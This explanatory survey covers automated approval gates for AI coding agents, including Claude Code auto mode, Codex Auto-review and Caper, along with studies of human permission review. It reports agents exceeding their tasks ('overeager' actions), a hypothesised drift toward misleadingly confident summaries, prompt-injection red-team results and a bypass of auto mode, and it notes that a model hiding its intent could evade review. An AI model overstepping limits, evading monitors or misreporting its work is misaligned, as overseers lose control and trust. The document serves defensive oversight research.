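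Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks and kept others secret. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

The shared attacks make this figure harder to interpret, because Anthropic had used them to improve the classifier. The secret attacks are a better test of whether the improvements generalise. On those, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had missed 12 out of 100 attacks before, it would miss about 8 afterwards. This is good evidence of progress against similar attacks, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The result also doesn't show whether the stricter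 classifier blocked more harmless actions.

In a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier caught far more planted dangerous commands than the testers did.

### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its programming agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When it needs to act outside those limits, it requests permission, and a second Codex agent approves or denies the request in place of the user.

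*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times. OpenAI estimates that stops fell by a factor of roughly 200 overall.

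The reviewer also sees more than Anthropic's classifier does. The table combines details from Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Main actions that skip review | Reading files and most edits in the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Agent's messages to the user | Hidden from the classifier | Visible to the reviewer |
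| Results from tools | Hidden from the classifier | Relevant results visible |
| Limit on blocked actions | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What happens at the limit | The user approves actions manually | Codex ends its current turn |

Seeing tool results could help OpenAI's reviewer check details such as where a job number came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to hostile text. The reviewer can also look up missing information, although it rarely does. If the user disagrees with a denial, they can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer considers this approval but can still refuse.

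To measure false blocks, Trębacz and colleagues ran Auto-review on requests that OpenAI's staff had already approved. It accepted 99.1% of them, so it rarely blocks what users allow. This doesn't show that Auto-review was right to accept them, since the staff may have approved harmful actions by mistake.

OpenAI used synthetic cases to measure how often Auto-review missed actions it should have denied. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent went too far in trying to help. It also denied 99.3% of actions prompted by hostile instructions in three categories of attack, but only 90.2% when the test included further categories, such as destructive deletion. OpenAI says that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. The 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used real cases.

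Testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to compare the two products directly. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

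The gap mostly reflects differences between the agents, not between the approval systems. With no approval system, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded without auto-review and 5.83% succeeded with it.

The perfect score also doesn't rule out other attacks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still succeed in up to 4% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports a case from August 2026, outside the test set, in which a researcher named Rehberger got past auto mode in three or four out of five runs.

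### Independent tests of auto mode

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested auto mode on harder cases than those in ordinary use. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (April 2026) gave it 128 tasks in managing software systems. The instructions for each task made the user's aim clear but left out something important, such as which resources the agent could change. The researchers then judged each of the 253 actions that changed something.

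Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because the classifier doesn't check edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. For example, when the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents sometimes edited a file that recorded the system's state, which could have the same effect as a dangerous command.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%. But ambiguous tasks are where a person's judgement would be most useful, since only the user knows what they meant. If the agent asked which resources it could change, the classifier could check its actions against the user's answer.

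*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared auto mode with other approval systems. It used GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, as the agent and an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the results test auto mode's rules and design more than the Claude models that normally run it. The comparison left out Codex Auto-review because most of the harms in the tests would happen inside the Codex sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't review actions.

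The SABER set contained 682 tasks with ordinary programming requests that could lead to harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. Another set of 102 tasks asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of these 102 tasks had a harmless copy with the same request and command, so the researchers could count how often harmless actions were blocked. The table includes the researchers' own system, Caper.

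| Approval system | SABER: harm | SABER: safely completed | Hidden harm: harm | Hidden harm: safely completed | Harmless copies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

For every 100 SABER tasks, auto mode led to about five fewer harmful outcomes than no approval, but the agent also completed about 13 fewer tasks safely. Blocked actions may not explain the whole drop in safe completions, since the agent without approval ran in a simpler program than Claude Code. But the comparison shows why a low rate of false blocks per action doesn't establish that an approval system has little effect on the agent's work.

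### Judging what a command does

The hidden-harm tasks pose the same basic problem as the room where the robot couldn't detect the rug. A command to clear old build files and recompile may delete only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, because a file in each project defines what the command does. An approver given only the request and the command can't distinguish the two cases.

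Caper gives the approver the missing information by running the command first. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command in a sandbox with no network access, and records what changes. A language model then compares those changes with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the results. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason so it can try something safer. In one test, a database update also deleted three tables. The approver detected that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update the user needed.

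To find out how much the recorded changes mattered, the researchers gave the same approver different information about the hidden-harm tasks.

| Information given to the approver | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless copies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted changes | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed changes | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the changes prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but with predictions the approver still blocked most of the harmless copies. Observing the changes nearly eliminated those false blocks. The timing of the judgement also mattered. In another system, where the agent saw a summary of file changes only after each command had run and could then undo them, harm remained in 35.3% of the tasks.

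Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to reach a decision, about as long as a person needs for a simple judgement, and cost about two cents per SABER task. It added roughly another half second for each approved command.

Running a command first is safe only if its effects stay inside the sandbox. Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall an email or cancel a payment, so it has to block the connection and judge the attempt. A command may also behave differently the next time it runs. The tests didn't include an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to evade it.

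## What human work remains, and how reliable is it?

Learned approval leaves people with fewer decisions, but they still have to make them well. Most of the experiments with robots and games used a simulated oracle that answered every question correctly. Studies in 2026 found that real people approve many actions they should probably reject, even when the system asks for approval at the right moment.

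### Dangerous commands in a coding session

Anthropic compared people with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt was different, so nothing dangerous ran.

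The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and a person, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, and the person would have had to answer every prompt. People rejected only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so they were least useful where the classifier failed.

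These catch rates don't account for false alarms. A reviewer that rejected everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier rejected in this experiment.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in their sessions, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit probably explains the testers' decline, although those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

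The setting was artificial because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a mistake. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product that did well. Software developer Simon Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, accepts that people stop checking when software keeps asking for confirmation, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about how well auto mode resists hostile instructions.

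In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They could still be reviewing carefully, because if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse. A plan explains a whole approach, while a permission prompt may show only one technical step. Users may also reject a plan just to have it changed, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

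Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do.

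### When the system asks about the right actions

A gate that asks only about the actions that matter could spare people most of these prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Yan preregistered the study, committing to the main analyses before collecting the data.

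Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying travel insurance, deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- They approved or rejected every action.
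- A model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the tasks.
- They wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Time per person | Unrequested actions carried out, out of 7 | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
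|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 2.8 | 40% |
| Model review | 10.0 | 120 s | 3.2 | 46% |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 129 s | 4.2 | 67% |

The reviewing model correctly sent every unrequested action to the user. It also reduced the number of prompts, and people spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight. But the final decision was theirs, and they still approved 142 of the 308 unrequested actions they saw, so only about half were stopped.

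User-written rules blocked unrequested actions least often. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules (81%) to "ask", which put off the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A stricter rule would often have been easy to choose. For example, all actions involving private data were unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

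Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome and 84% of the model-review group approved. The group still approved the other six 40% of the time, including 43% of the time when the request was to read private messages.

Some approvals also contradicted participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. In the group with rules, 56 later prompts concerned an unrequested action that matched an earlier answer of "never", and participants approved 24 of them.

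Yan found that user-written rules blocked less than requiring approval for every action, and this difference was statistically reliable. The difference between rules and model review was less certain after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants reported high control under all three arrangements, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

The day was scripted and involved no real money or messages, which may have made people more permissive. Yan also recruited some participants for the rules group later, without random assignment, but the original random sample gave a similar result. The comparison of approval rates was exploratory and covered different sets of actions, since people with rules saw only the actions they had set to "ask".

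### Attention, information and fatigue

Software practitioners describe similar habits in their own work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one description of what they do:

- 48% said they read requests carefully.
- 34% said they skim them.
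- 21% said they approve by default.
- 34% said they had become less careful over time.

Volunteers reported these figures about their own behaviour, and the true figures may be worse. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. Another, with three hours left to deliver some code, planned to read none of it and just test whether it worked.

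In the survey, 77% said they check a request more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when the request is unexpected. In addition, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent as it works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites similar evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. People who approve most requests can therefore still oversee the agent in other ways, although an interruption may come too late for an action that takes effect immediately.

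Even an attentive person needs the right information to judge an agent's request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

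Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
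| The same information, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last kind of prompt stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. Arranging it this way seemed to help more than showing the full log, but that difference could be due to chance.

The better decisions took about twice as long. At 33 seconds each, judging the roughly 40 actions in a typical Claude Code session would take 22 minutes, compared with just over three minutes at five seconds each. Spending 33 seconds may be reasonable for a few important actions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to systems their customers rely on.

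In real use, people would probably catch fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did. The volunteers had no other task, and on average half the requests they reviewed were unsafe. Even with the shortest prompt, they rejected 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, where each tester saw only one dangerous command.

Asking a human reviewer more questions could make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, until reliability reaches 20%. By the 50th request, the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous actions.

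Turan applied the simulation to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of them risky enough to need a person's attention. When the gate sent all 125 to the reviewer, 57% of the risky actions got through. When it sent only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores, 42% got through. The gate let some risky actions run unchecked, but the reviewer was fresher for the rest. The result depends on how quickly the reviewer's performance declines, which Turan assumed rather than measured. The simulation also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, which is optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

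A gate could account for human fatigue. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) note that most methods for dividing decisions between a model and a person assume the person's accuracy stays constant. Their gate also factors in how many cases the person has already handled, so it can leave a difficult case to the model when the person is likely to be tired. It classified images more accurately than earlier methods with the same amount of human work, but the people in these tests were also simulated.

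### Why habitual approvals make poor labels

Mistaken approvals do more damage when a developer uses them to train a model, because the model learns to repeat them. If people rejected dangerous actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would label about 86 of every 100 dangerous actions "acceptable", and more data of the same kind would not correct this.

Having several people vote on each action can let more dangerous actions through. If three people each have an independent 13.6% chance of rejecting a dangerous action, a majority will reject it only 5% of the time. Requiring only one rejection to block an action would raise this to 36%, but would cause more false alarms.

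Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so a tool shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user wants the same decision automated. This is a particular problem for systems that predict a user's answers from past ones, such as Wu and colleagues' data-sharing assistant.

A rejection can also be hard to interpret. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Rejecting a command may mean the agent should find another method, or that it shouldn't pursue the result at all. A model trained only on the rejected command can't learn which one the person meant.

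Training on approvals could also change how agents present their work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever is quick to read and sounds confident. If training rewards approval, agents learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful checking even less likely. The paper doesn't test this risk in an experiment, but the same weakness appears whenever an agent trains against an imperfect judge.

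Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking reviewers by planting known errors among the agent's requests. A missed error is direct evidence that a reviewer has stopped paying attention, and an employer could respond by giving that person a break or a different task. A developer could also use the results to decide which approvals are reliable enough for training.

Measuring a reviewer this way takes many planted errors. If someone catches three out of 20, their true catch rate could be from 3% to 38%, at 95% confidence. If one request in 20 is planted, even that rough estimate takes 400 requests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance.

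A sudden drop in the time reviewers spend on each request is another warning sign, and it can be detected without planting errors. It may be better to collect training labels separately from everyday work, in short sessions where a rested person sees the consequences of each action. Each label takes longer this way, but fewer will be wrong.

### Adding up the full cost

The number of queries is only one part of what supervision costs. A full account has six parts:

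total cost = demonstrations + labels + queries + audits + retraining + missed harm

- **Demonstrations** take the time needed to perform the task and to repeat any recordings that aren't good enough.
- **Labels** are the judgements that train the approval model before anyone relies on it.
- **Queries** take the time to judge each request, plus the time to switch to it from other work. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) expects a live answer about one state to cost more than one extra recorded example, by a ratio that depends on the application.
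- **Audits** are checks on actions that the agent took without asking. If 10,000 unreviewed actions include two dangerous ones, a random audit of 500 has only a 10% chance of including either. At 33 seconds per action, the audit would take more than four and a half hours.
- **Retraining** requires new demonstrations and labels when the task, the tools or the surroundings change. If an approval model takes ten hours of labelling and then saves one hour a week, it pays for itself after ten weeks, as long as nothing important changes before then.
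- **Missed harm** is the number of harmful actions that get through, multiplied by the cost of putting each one right. If nobody can undo the harm, no number of saved hours makes up for it, and the designer has to limit the risk directly.

A method that reduces one of these burdens often increases another. In Yan's study, user-written rules cut the prompts from 18 to 11 and saved each person about 13 seconds compared with approving every action. But the agent also carried out 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. If undoing one takes more than about ten seconds, the user loses time overall.

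Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, measured this trade-off over 400 attempts to drive a simulated robot through a narrow gap. Before each attempt, a gate assigned the driving to either the robot or a person using remote control. Each run by a person counted as one unit of human time and gave the robot a demonstration to learn from. Each failure counted as five units, because someone had to rescue the robot.

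The gate estimated the robot's chance of success from its starting position. Under these costs, it should call the person when the chance of failure is above 20%, because a 20% chance of losing five units is an expected loss of one unit, the same as calling the person. Rigter and colleagues also varied how optimistic the gate's estimates were when it had little evidence, and compared the gate with a fixed schedule in which the person did all the early runs. The table shows averages over 15 repetitions, with failure counts calculated from the total cost.

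| Who drives | Runs by a person | Failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, very optimistic | 67 | 74 | 438 |
| Gate, moderately optimistic | 110 | 51 | 366 |
| Gate, least optimistic | 144 | 43 | 358 |
| Person for the first 70 runs, then robot | 70 | 89 | 517 |
| Person for the first 100 runs, then robot | 100 | 62 | 409 |
| Person for the first 130 runs, then robot | 130 | 44 | 349 |

The very optimistic gate called the person less than half as often as the least optimistic one, but it required 22% more human work in total. It saved the person 77 demonstrations but caused about 31 more failures. At those counts, it would have reduced the total work only if rescuing the robot took less than about two and a half times as long as a demonstration.

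Giving 130 demonstrations first worked about as well as the best gate, because the robot could learn this task from demonstrations alone. But a designer wouldn't know in advance that 130 was a good number, and stopping at 70 raised the cost by almost half.

Calling the person less often isn't always a mistake. In a harder task, where a robot arm pushed a block across a table, the most optimistic gate had the lowest cost of the three, although the differences were small compared with the variation between repetitions. On this task, all three gates had lower costs than the fixed schedules.

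The timing of the calls matters as well as their number. In a test with a real robot driving through a doorway, the gate and a fixed schedule each used 142 demonstrations. The robot failed about 60 times with the gate and 75 with the schedule, though Rigter and colleagues ran each method only once.

These calculations assume that the person always succeeds. If people sometimes approve harmful actions, each query is worth less. Ignoring false alarms, a query saves more than it costs only if

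chance of harm × chance that the person stops it × cost of the harm > cost of the query

Suppose a harmful action takes eight hours to fix, and a query takes four and a half minutes, including the time to switch tasks. If the person catches 76% of harmful actions, as the volunteers with the best prompts did, a query saves time on average when the chance of harm is above about 1.2%, or one in 80. If the person catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance has to be above about 7%, or one in 15. A gate designed for a careful reviewer would therefore send an inattentive one many queries that take more time than they save.
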